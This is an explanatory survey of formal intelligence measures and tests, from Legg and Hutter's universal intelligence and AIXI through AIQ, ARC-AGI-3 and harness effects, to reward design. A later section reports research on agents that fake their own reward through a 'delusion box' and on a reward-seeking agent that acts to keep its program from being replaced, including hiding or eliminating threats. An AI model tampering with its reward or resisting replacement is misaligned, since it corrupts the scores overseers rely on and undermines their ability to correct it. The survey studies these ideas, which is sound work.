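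The result also weakens earlier claims about AIXI. In 2007 Legg and Hutter cited proofs that AIXI converges to the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can. Leike and Hutter point out that the relevant theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments. With a bad universal Turing machine, AIXI may keep playing the first slot machine that pays anything and never try the one beside it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard, but repeats that a bad choice of starting probabilities can stop it from ever acting optimally.

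More exploration would help. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which eventually does well on average in every computable environment, whichever machine is used. But to do so, it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, is less concerned about the choice of machine. It says the choice is often considered irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice, and suggests training on as much varied data as possible. That may be good advice for building an agent, but it does not tell a tester which machine to use. Until someone finds a natural machine, Υ is a family of measures, one for each machine, and whoever picks the machine has some control over which agents score highest.

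### Computability, bounded rewards and other utilities

Nobody can calculate K in general, so nobody can calculate Υ. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition and not a test. They compare it with defining a random sequence as one with no regularity. We can check a sequence for many regularities but not all of them, and it would be foolish to define randomness as passing today's checks, because someone could build a regular sequence that passes them all. Similarly, a tester can sample environments and use a computable substitute for K. This reply seems fair, although any such approximation still has the problem of the reference machine.

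Other critics find the bound on total reward unrealistic, because nothing in the physical universe limits how much reward an agent can collect. Legg and Hutter answer that the universe contains no rewards until something interprets its state as good or bad for an agent. Strictly, a separate goal system should sit between the agent and the environment, and the bound would apply to that system. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment, which leaves open what happens when an agent can interfere with that system.

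A more technical weakness of Legg and Hutter's bound on total reward is that it does not guarantee that an environment has a best policy. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter and Cole Wyeth replace rewards with a utility function over whole histories, which a version of AIXI maximises. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference. They also give an example where continuity fails and there is no best policy. An agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the round in which it presses. Waiting one more round is always better, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best. The total reward never exceeds 1, so this game satisfies Legg and Hutter's bound.

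Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing predictions at some point, so their utilities over histories depend on how we interpret the stopping. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in round t is weighted by 2^(−t). If the end means death, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. If we instead treat the end as ignorance and assume the worst rewards that remain possible, which here are 1 per round, always choosing action 2 has value 4/3 and becomes the better policy. The two interpretations agree under Legg and Hutter's original rewards because those include 0.

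### No Free Lunch and the giant table

Some critics argue that the No Free Lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods perform equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. For example, any fixed method of predicting the next digit gets an average of 1.5 digits right across the eight binary sequences of length three. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure does not weight problems equally. If 000 and 111 count more than irregular sequences, a method that predicts repetition does better than other methods.

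The reply is correct, but it means that without the weights no agent would be more intelligent than any other, and the weights change with the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues mention a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds is not what we need from a system that has to be useful in ours. They respond that one could restrict the set of worlds, but only by making strong additional assumptions.

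The philosopher Ned Block raised a different worry about tests of behaviour. He imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and so passes the test seemingly without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they don't care about this. An agent with a high score can solve a huge range of problems, and its score is the same whether its methods are clever or absurdly inefficient. They also reject efficiency as part of the definition, remarking that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

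A theorem by Leike and Hutter gives a precise version of Block's machine. Under discounting, late rewards hardly matter, so a table that lists AIXI's actions for enough steps scores almost as well as AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.95, 90 steps are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. A high score therefore does not logically require any reasoning inside the agent, but it is hard to see how anyone would obtain such a table. Even with only two possible signals at each step, the 90-step table would need about 10²⁷ entries, and no program could fill in the table for every number of steps, because AIXI is not computable.

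### What success at many goals requires

Legg and Hutter assert that an agent must learn about the structure of its environment to earn much reward. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held the opposing view that the world is its own best model, so an agent can respond to what it senses without representing anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, agents able to achieve many goals must have learned how their environment behaves.

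Their agents receive instructions and not rewards. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if it achieves each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem says that anyone who can see what the agent does for each goal can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

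√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time. We tell the agent to either press the left button and then see at most r heads in 100 tosses, or press the right button and then see more than r. A competent agent presses right when r is 50 and left when r is 95. If we vary r, the agent switches near 80, and from that we can infer the probability it has been acting on. Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that often fell short of the required competence.

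The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can pick the action most likely to work without knowing any probabilities. Even for other agents, the model may leave out rare events. The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, that its rules do not change, and that every state can be reached from every other. This last condition rules out the irreversible traps that Leike and Hutter use against AIXI, and the questioner's gun. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the other conditions. Under its weaker conditions, agents that act partly at random must still learn a representation of their environment, but an observer can extract only a poorer model from them.

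*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for anything from simulators to programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of approximate probabilities that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. Block's giant table would contain a world model in this sense if it covered enough goals, even though nothing in it makes a prediction. The theorem therefore shows what information a capable agent must have, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't cover finding out what a tester rewards, because these agents are told each goal in a formal language.

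## Tests in which the agent must discover what is rewarded

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence, but a tester can estimate it by choosing environments at random and averaging the rewards an agent earns in them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) wrote software that does this and called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

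### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness generate random bits until they form a complete program, which avoids having to find each environment's shortest program. Any given 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−20), so shorter programs appear more often and a plain average of the rewards is already weighted. In an earlier test that did calculate complexities, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs.

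Legg and Veness use programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, as environments. In each round the program reads the agent's latest action and some of its earlier ones. The program's first output is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and its second is the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. They discard programs that never read or never write, and programs that need more than 1,000 computing steps in a round.

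One such test runs each program twice, reversing the sign of every reward the second time. Suppose a program reads the agent's action, a number from 0 to 4, and returns it as both observation and reward, with the rewards scaled evenly from −100 for action 0 to 100 for action 4. An agent that always chooses 4 averages zero over the two runs. An agent that tries each action once and then repeats the best one earns a total of zero in the first five rounds of each run and 100 in every later round, averaging 95 over 100 rounds.

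Legg and Veness run each test a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. Any agent that ignores its rewards also scores zero, even if it predicts every observation perfectly, because it behaves the same way in both runs and its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. To score above zero, an agent has to use the rewards to find out what earns them.

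Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores observations.
- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some credit for a later reward.
- HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate as well.
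- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI.

After 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked in this order, with MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter sessions every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI was no longer first because its complex model of the environment takes a long time to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score. Increasing its memory depth stopped helping at about eight, although Legg and Veness suspect that sessions of 50,000 rounds were too short to show the benefit.

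Legg and Veness expected this ranking and take it as a sign that the measure behaves sensibly. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the number of symbols and the order of the two outputs. But these are all small variations on BF, the only reference machine they tried, and they describe the result as one data point. Leike and Hutter's contrived machines are very different from BF. Many of the sampled environments are also tiny. Almost 40% of the programs have ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found those with fewer than five uninteresting. Many environments with about 30 symbols already seemed incomprehensible to them.

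### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that would work for a person, an ape or a program of unknown speed, and that a tester could stop at any moment. They objected to the original weights because, by their estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would have about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the more complex and interesting ones. They also placed two conditions on the environments.

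One condition, set by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, is that environments be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and random actions earn zero on average. If rewards are never negative, even an agent that acts at random accumulates more of them as the test goes on, so a high total may be due only to the test's length. Negative rewards can be given without punishment. For example, an ape could get no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling one and two for a high one.

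In one example, a robot has three buttons, one for each of three cells. One cell contains a white ball, another contains a black ball, and the third is empty. The robot earns 1 for pressing the white ball's button, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty cell's. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and the black ball is never there. Always pressing the first button therefore earns an average of 0.5 per round, always pressing either of the others loses an average of 0.25, and pressing at random averages zero, whereas a robot that always presses the white ball's button earns 1 per round.

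So when the rewards are balanced, random pressing earns nothing on average, but a robot that always presses the first button still gets half the maximum without learning anything. Running the environment again with the rewards reversed, as Legg and Veness do, would bring that robot's average down to zero.

The other condition is that the agent must always be able to affect its rewards. Whatever it has done so far, it must still have two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within some fixed number of steps. This excludes environments that give the same rewards whatever the agent does, and traps like the one Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. In such a trap, the agent's behaviour can no longer affect its score, so the rest of the session wastes testing time.

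The agent's choices must always make a difference to its rewards, but the agent need not be able to undo its mistakes. For example, a wrong door may lead permanently to a room where rewards range only from −1 to −0.9. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach positions from which every move loses, though a tester could fix that by giving a higher score for losing later. The condition also rules out situations where a mistake is fatal, such as Legg and Hutter's questioner with a gun, so a reckless agent may do better in the test than it would in the world.

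The test adapts to the agent. It starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond, because the tester may not know how fast the agent is. After each environment, the time limit grows by half, and the level of complexity changes by half the average reward, so an average of 0.5 raises the level by 25% and an average of −0.5 lowers it by 25%. No environment appears twice, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one. The score is the average over all environments so far, so the tester can stop at any point and still have an estimate.

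Speed strongly affects scores under these rules. Fifty environments take about 21 minutes, but the first 35 last less than a second each and less than three seconds in total. A person who needs a second for each move can't act in any of those 35 and scores zero in all of them. Even perfect play in the remaining 15 would give a score of only 0.3, while a fast program could get close to 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want speed to count, but they allow a longer starting limit if the tester knows something about the agent. Two agents may then take different tests, which the design was meant to avoid.

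They also had to stop agents from profiting from luck. An agent could act at random until its average was positive and then do nothing for the rest of the session. Under their rule, an agent that makes 40 moves in the first half of a session and then stops gets credit for only the first 20. If it makes one lucky move at the start and then stops, that move doesn't count.

### People against a Q-learning program

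In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of this test, without the time limits, to 20 people and a Q-learning program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

Each exercise takes place in a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move through it in a repeating pattern and leave rewards in the cells they visit, positive for Good and negative for Evil. The player can see where everyone is but doesn't know which character is which. Human players saw the characters as neutral symbols and the rewards as upward or downward arrows. The seven exercises had three to nine cells and 20 to 80 steps each, for a total of 350 steps.

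The program averaged a reward of 0.259 per step and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 20 pairs of tests, the published figures are compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.05 for people or 0.09 for the program. Both did worse when the pattern was more complex, and the correlation between complexity and reward was stronger for the program (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

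Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. Legg and Veness had earlier counted their results in favour of AIQ because the agents they thought more intelligent scored higher. Both judged a test by whether its scores matched their existing opinions about which agents are more intelligent. That is reasonable when the opinion is as secure as "people are more intelligent than a table of numbers". But if we trust a test only when its scores match our opinions, we can't use it to settle the cases we are unsure about.

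The scores may be accurate for these exercises even if their average does not measure general intelligence. Good and Evil repeat a fixed sequence and never react to the player, and little that someone learns in one exercise helps in the next. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the test's method of sampling environments, which favours simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction, even in complex environments. They recommend environments in which knowledge accumulates and other agents respond.

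The preparation was also unequal. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose the program's learning rate and discount factor by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, in episodes of 10,000 steps. At one episode per session, that comes to four billion steps. The people got a page of instructions but, unlike the program, could carry experience from one exercise to the next.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test closer to what Insa-Cabrera and colleagues recommended, because later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation is a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The test is a set of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five action keys and an undo key, and may also be able to click on a cell. The player must work out the rules and what counts as winning without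 being told either.

An AI system receives the same short prompt for every game, which includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The system has to find out what counts as winning. After each action, it receives the new grid. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the grid comes as text, along with the number of the current level, and that the system can't see its score. The only clear sign of success is reaching the next level, so the reward is very sparse. The designers accepted a game only if random play would complete a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the introductory levels.

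The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people playing for the first time. The amount of thinking it does between actions does not affect the score. For each level, the formula divides the number of actions people need by the number the system needs and squares the result. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it needs 50, it gets 4%, and the official test stops it at around that point. Later levels count for more, so a system that matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

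In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent's score is the reward it receives, but here the two differ. OpenAI reports that nobody tells the models how the foundation will score them, so a model can't know that extra actions lower its score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the penalty for unguided exploration is quadratic. A model that uses a few extra moves to check its understanding loses points. The human players weren't paid to save actions either. They received a fee for the session and $5 for each game they completed.

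The foundation reports that people can solve every game. Ten people tried each one, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. The human action count for each level comes from the people who finished it. An ordinary player would score well below 100%, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### One model, two scores

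According to the April revision of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%, when the foundation released the test in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% until Claude Opus 5 broke it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a score of 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

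The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's actions. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one action to the next, and a feature called compaction condenses a long history instead of dropping the oldest part. OpenAI had already tested these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July against the official harness of the time.

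| Model and games | Harness shared by all models | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning effort, semi-private games | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort, semi-private games | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the 96.7%. Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and the better memory than with maximum effort and the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

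OpenAI's account of the July harness suggests why memory matters so much. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold at most the last 42 grids. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game. A model that took as many would lose the start of the level before reaching the end, and would have to rely on whatever it had copied into its notes.

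The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% each measure the model together with its harness, because a policy chooses actions from the history and the harness determines how much of the history the model can use. If we count the harness as part of the agent, these are the scores of two different agents that share a model. If we count it as part of the environment, they are one agent's scores in two different environments.

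The foundation has good reason to be suspicious of harnesses, because a harness can contain strategies that people worked out, and the score then partly measures those people's intelligence. A team at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the score was 0.0% with or without it. The foundation also concludes from the 97.1% that models can perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues the opposite, that perception determines the results and planning does not. If that is right, low scores partly reflect the difficulty of seeing shapes in a grid of numbers, which the human players never had to do.

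Unlike the Duke harness, the Provider Adapter has general features that OpenAI also uses in its products, and they contain nothing about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers have no access to this harness. That is a fair complaint about the ranking but a weaker one about Astra, because the 99.9% shows that Astra can win these games when it has its usual memory, and the 62.7% doesn't contradict this. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5 because both models face the same interface, though that interface may handicap one model more than the other, depending on how each developer trained its model to remember.

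With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human players cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world.

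### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet proposed in 2019 measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how well it performs a particular task. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, but a skill the agent had from the start counts as much as one it learned.

The machine with the stored combination opens the lock with the code 2105 in one try, and agent B, whose designer built in the meaning of the display, needs nine. Suppose a newcomer that has to work out what the display means needs 30. If B sets the baseline, the ARC-AGI-3 formula gives the newcomer (9/30)², or 9%, and gives the machine the maximum. On a lock with a different code, the machine fails, while the newcomer, which now understands the display, can do as well as B. Legg and Hutter's sum over both locks would rank B first. On Chollet's view, the newcomer has shown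 the most intelligence because it is the only one of the three that learned anything.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. They are the same only if the players start with similar knowledge, since a player who already knows a game needs few actions and learns nothing. To try to meet this condition, the foundation designs the games to rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce. The games contain no letters, digits, familiar pictures or conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games are different enough, the designers ask whether a single program that solves both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

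These precautions may not be enough. In the earlier ARC tests, which give models the grids as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers by their correct colours, although the prompt didn't name the test or include the colour code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. It also believes that training on huge numbers of similar tasks, whether deliberate or not, had raised scores on those tests. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard excludes, as far as possible, systems specially prepared for the test, but nobody can tell from a score how much a model has practised on similar games.

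When agents differ in prior knowledge, an external score still measures how well each one does on a given set of tasks with the knowledge and skill it already has. That is useful to someone who needs an agent for similar tasks and doesn't care where its skill came from. The score can also be used for comparisons in which prior knowledge is the same on both sides. Astra's training was identical under both harnesses, so the gap between its scores is evidence about the effect of memory. A comparison between Astra and a person is harder to interpret because their experience before the first move is so different.

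The foundation's data could be used to measure learning more directly. For each level, the foundation estimates the fewest actions that a player who already understood the game would need, and compares this with the best first attempt by a person. The difference is roughly the number of actions spent finding out how the game works. A large difference shows that a player had much to discover or was slow to discover it, while a small one may mean that the player learned quickly or already knew how the game works.

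## Where the reward is computed, and what happens if the agent can reach it

Legg and Veness's software computes each reward on the tester's side, so an agent can change its reward only through the actions the test allows. An agent in the physical world may have other ways to change its reward, because whatever computes it is a physical object that the agent might be able to reach.

### A separate goal system

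The universe itself contains no rewards, so something has to supply them, and in people the body does. The pain of touching a hot stove, for example, comes from the nervous system, not the stove. Reward therefore seems to be part of the agent, but then the agent could reward itself at will, which Legg and Hutter compare to a person taking drugs.

In the description they consider more accurate, a separate goal system reads the state of the environment and sends the agent its reward. For the four-digit lock, this system could be a sensor that sends a 1 whenever the bolt slides back. The sensor may be inside the same robot as the agent, as long as the agent can't rewire it.

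Legg and Hutter treat the goal system as part of the environment, so a tester can set the task just by specifying the environment. But this removes the distinction between a reward for opening the lock and a reward for short-circuiting the sensor, because both are actions after which the environment gives a reward of 1.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) restores this difference by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world, which the paper calls the inner environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that shows whatever the agent likes.

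Ring and Orseau ask what four agents would do with the box. All four are modelled on AIXI and have unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau assume that the agents have already explored enough to think a box is likely to exist. The inner environment has no information about what the box is doing. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of the arguments are rigorous proofs.

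The first agent seeks reward, which is part of its observation, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it believes with probability P that there is a box, and expects an average reward of r per step if there is one and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

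P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent needs to be about 77% sure of the box if it can earn 0.7 by ordinary work, but only 50% sure if ordinary work earns it nothing.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. Suppose agent B's goal is to see the lock's display show 4, meaning that all four digits are right. B expects to need nine tries by ordinary means, whereas the box can show a 4 at the next step. By Ring and Orseau's argument, B uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box will work is above 2^(1 − 9), or about 0.4%. This assumes that the goal-seeker's utility depends only on its observations, so a fake 4 gives the same utility as a real one.

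The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes roughly log₂(1/p) mistakes before settling on an explanation to which it initially gave probability p. Suppose it initially gave a probability of one in a thousand to there being a box of some kind, and one in a million to the exact environment it is in. It will be convinced of the box after about 10 mistakes but would need about 20 to learn the exact environment. So it finds the box first, programs it to show only zeros, and predicts them perfectly.

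The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. If it blocks its view with the box, what it sees will fit every environment that contains a box. With the same figures, it then can't reduce the remaining possibilities below one in a thousand, whereas looking at the inner environment can reduce them towards one in a million. The agent therefore avoids constant use of the box. This argument covers only an optimal version that already knows the true environment, but Ring and Orseau expect similar behaviour from a version that has to learn it.

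"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. This agent resists the delusion box, but it can't be given anyone else's goal. For example, a tester can't set it the task of opening a lock. It will open the lock if it expects to learn something, and once it understands how the lock works, it has no reason to open it again.

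### Protecting the box

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that gives itself the maximum reward can still be harmful if it has something to lose, even though it has no more reward to gain from the world. In the second half of their paper, the environment stores the agent's program and can change it.

Ring and Orseau work through a case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original program can get a reward of 1 at every step from the box, so it loses reward only if the environment replaces it. The optimal reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. It also stays well informed, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents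 have to overwrite what they see, so they can no longer detect threats. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to what drugs do to people.

The goal-seeking agent might therefore look for safety before using the box. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as possible ways to find it. Or the agent might pursue its real goal, if that is safe enough.

The equivalence with survival holds only for an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and only if true information about the reward still reaches the agent by another route. An agent that has to learn about dangers may become too cautious. Suppose action 0 deletes a survival-seeking agent's program for one step and restores it at the next. After enough interruptions, the agent will never try action 0 again, so it will never find out if the action becomes harmless.

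### Received reward as a score

With the box set to report a reward of 1, B gets the maximum reward without opening a lock, much as it got a perfect score by keeping its own records. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, this is success. Environments with a delusion box are computable, so the measure's sum includes infinitely many of them, and in each one an agent that ignores the box does worse than one that uses it. This is consistent with their definition of the agent's goal as getting reward. B may even have needed considerable intelligence to discover the box and program it. But the external reward was meant to let the tester choose the task, and the score no longer shows whether B can open locks.

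The tester can keep a separate record, for example with a second sensor on the bolt that isn't connected to B. This works if B can't reach the second sensor either. Every test based on reward depends on an assumption like this, which becomes less secure as agents become more capable, because they can reach more things.

We might avoid the problem by giving the agent a utility function over the world. Suppose B's utility depends on whether the bolt is open and not on what the display shows. When B considers using the box, it predicts that the display will show 4 while the bolt stays shut. The plan has no value to B, so B works on the lock instead. Ring and Orseau's argument about goal-seeking agents doesn't apply, because it requires utility to depend only on observations.

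This removes the motive for self-deception, but someone has to write the utility function. B can learn about the bolt only through its observations. A utility function over whole histories can also depend on B's actions, so it could assign no value to any 4 that appeared while the box was altering the display. But the designer would then have to foresee every other form of tampering. Otherwise the function has to refer to the bolt itself, which means finding the bolt in B's model of the world. That is hard if the model is an arbitrary computer program, as it is for AIXI, because such a program may have no part that corresponds to a bolt.

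Giving B a utility function over the world also doesn't fix the test. If this works, it makes B trustworthy, but the next agent may have a different utility function, and a tester who sees only a high score can't tell the two agents apart.

### Rewards chosen for their results

Rewards that arise inside an agent can be useful, unlike those from the delusion box. Animals are successful agents, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that an animal's reward signals always arise within the animal, for example in its dopamine system. In this sense, they say, "all rewards are internal". But the part of the animal that learns doesn't control these signals. It receives them from another part of the same body, much as Legg and Hutter's agent receives its rewards from a goal system.

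Where a reward is computed doesn't determine who decides what to reward. An animal computes its own rewards, but evolution shaped what it finds rewarding. Singh and colleagues imitate this in a simulation. They define a fitness function, which measures how well an agent does over its lifetime, and search for the reward function that gives a learning agent the highest average fitness across many environments.

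In the first experiment, the agent lives in a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms. One randomly chosen corner has food, and another has water. After eating, the agent is not hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning.

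Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gets 0.04 more for not being thirsty, although water has no fitness value in itself. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent rarely went thirsty but ate too little.

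The second experiment replaces the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes one step after the agent opens the box, so the agent has to eat it immediately. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food for the first 10,000, so a reward for eating could not teach it anything during that time.

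The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This small difference made the agent practise opening boxes during the first half of its life, when they were empty. An observer who saw only that half might describe the behaviour as play. When food appeared, the agent immediately started eating at close to its full rate, while an agent rewarded only for fitness still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

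Internal rewards that differ from fitness can help an agent because it is a limited learner. An agent that could instantly work out the best policy would do best if rewarded for fitness itself. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply this idea to AI design and argue that a designer can choose an agent's internal rewards to serve the designer's own goals. According to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, searching for reward functions might be particularly useful when environments vary, when they change over time, and when the agent's life is short.

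The experiments still rely on an external standard. Singh and colleagues needed the fitness function to decide which of the 3,240 reward functions was best. If they had compared the agents by the rewards each received, an agent that got 1.0 in every state would have won. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), no central program ranks the agents. Each simulated agent inherits a reward function from its parent, and whether it dies or has offspring depends on its age and energy. The standard is still external to the agent, because the simulated world determines which agents survive.

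### Rewards that people make from goals

People can apparently create a reward within seconds, whereas evolution takes many generations. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, used a learning task, brain scans and computational models to study whether people can learn from an outcome whose only value is that it matches their current goal. Their preprint, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, describes the goals as abstract fractal images that people had seen only once. The images substituted for rewards and produced reliable reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. McDougle and colleagues also found evidence that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control, may help shape these signals.

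*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), a follow-up, measures the drawbacks of this ability. People learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures, with each picture appearing 12 times per block of trials. In some blocks, a correct press earned a point. In others, people first saw two fractal images, one labelled as the goal and one as the nongoal, and a correct press brought up the goal image.

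The 54 people in the first experiment were more accurate with points than with fractals, even when a block had only one goal image to remember. The difference was probably 3 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy fell further as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four. People recognised the goal images about as reliably as they recognised points, so they weren't simply failing to notice when they had succeeded.

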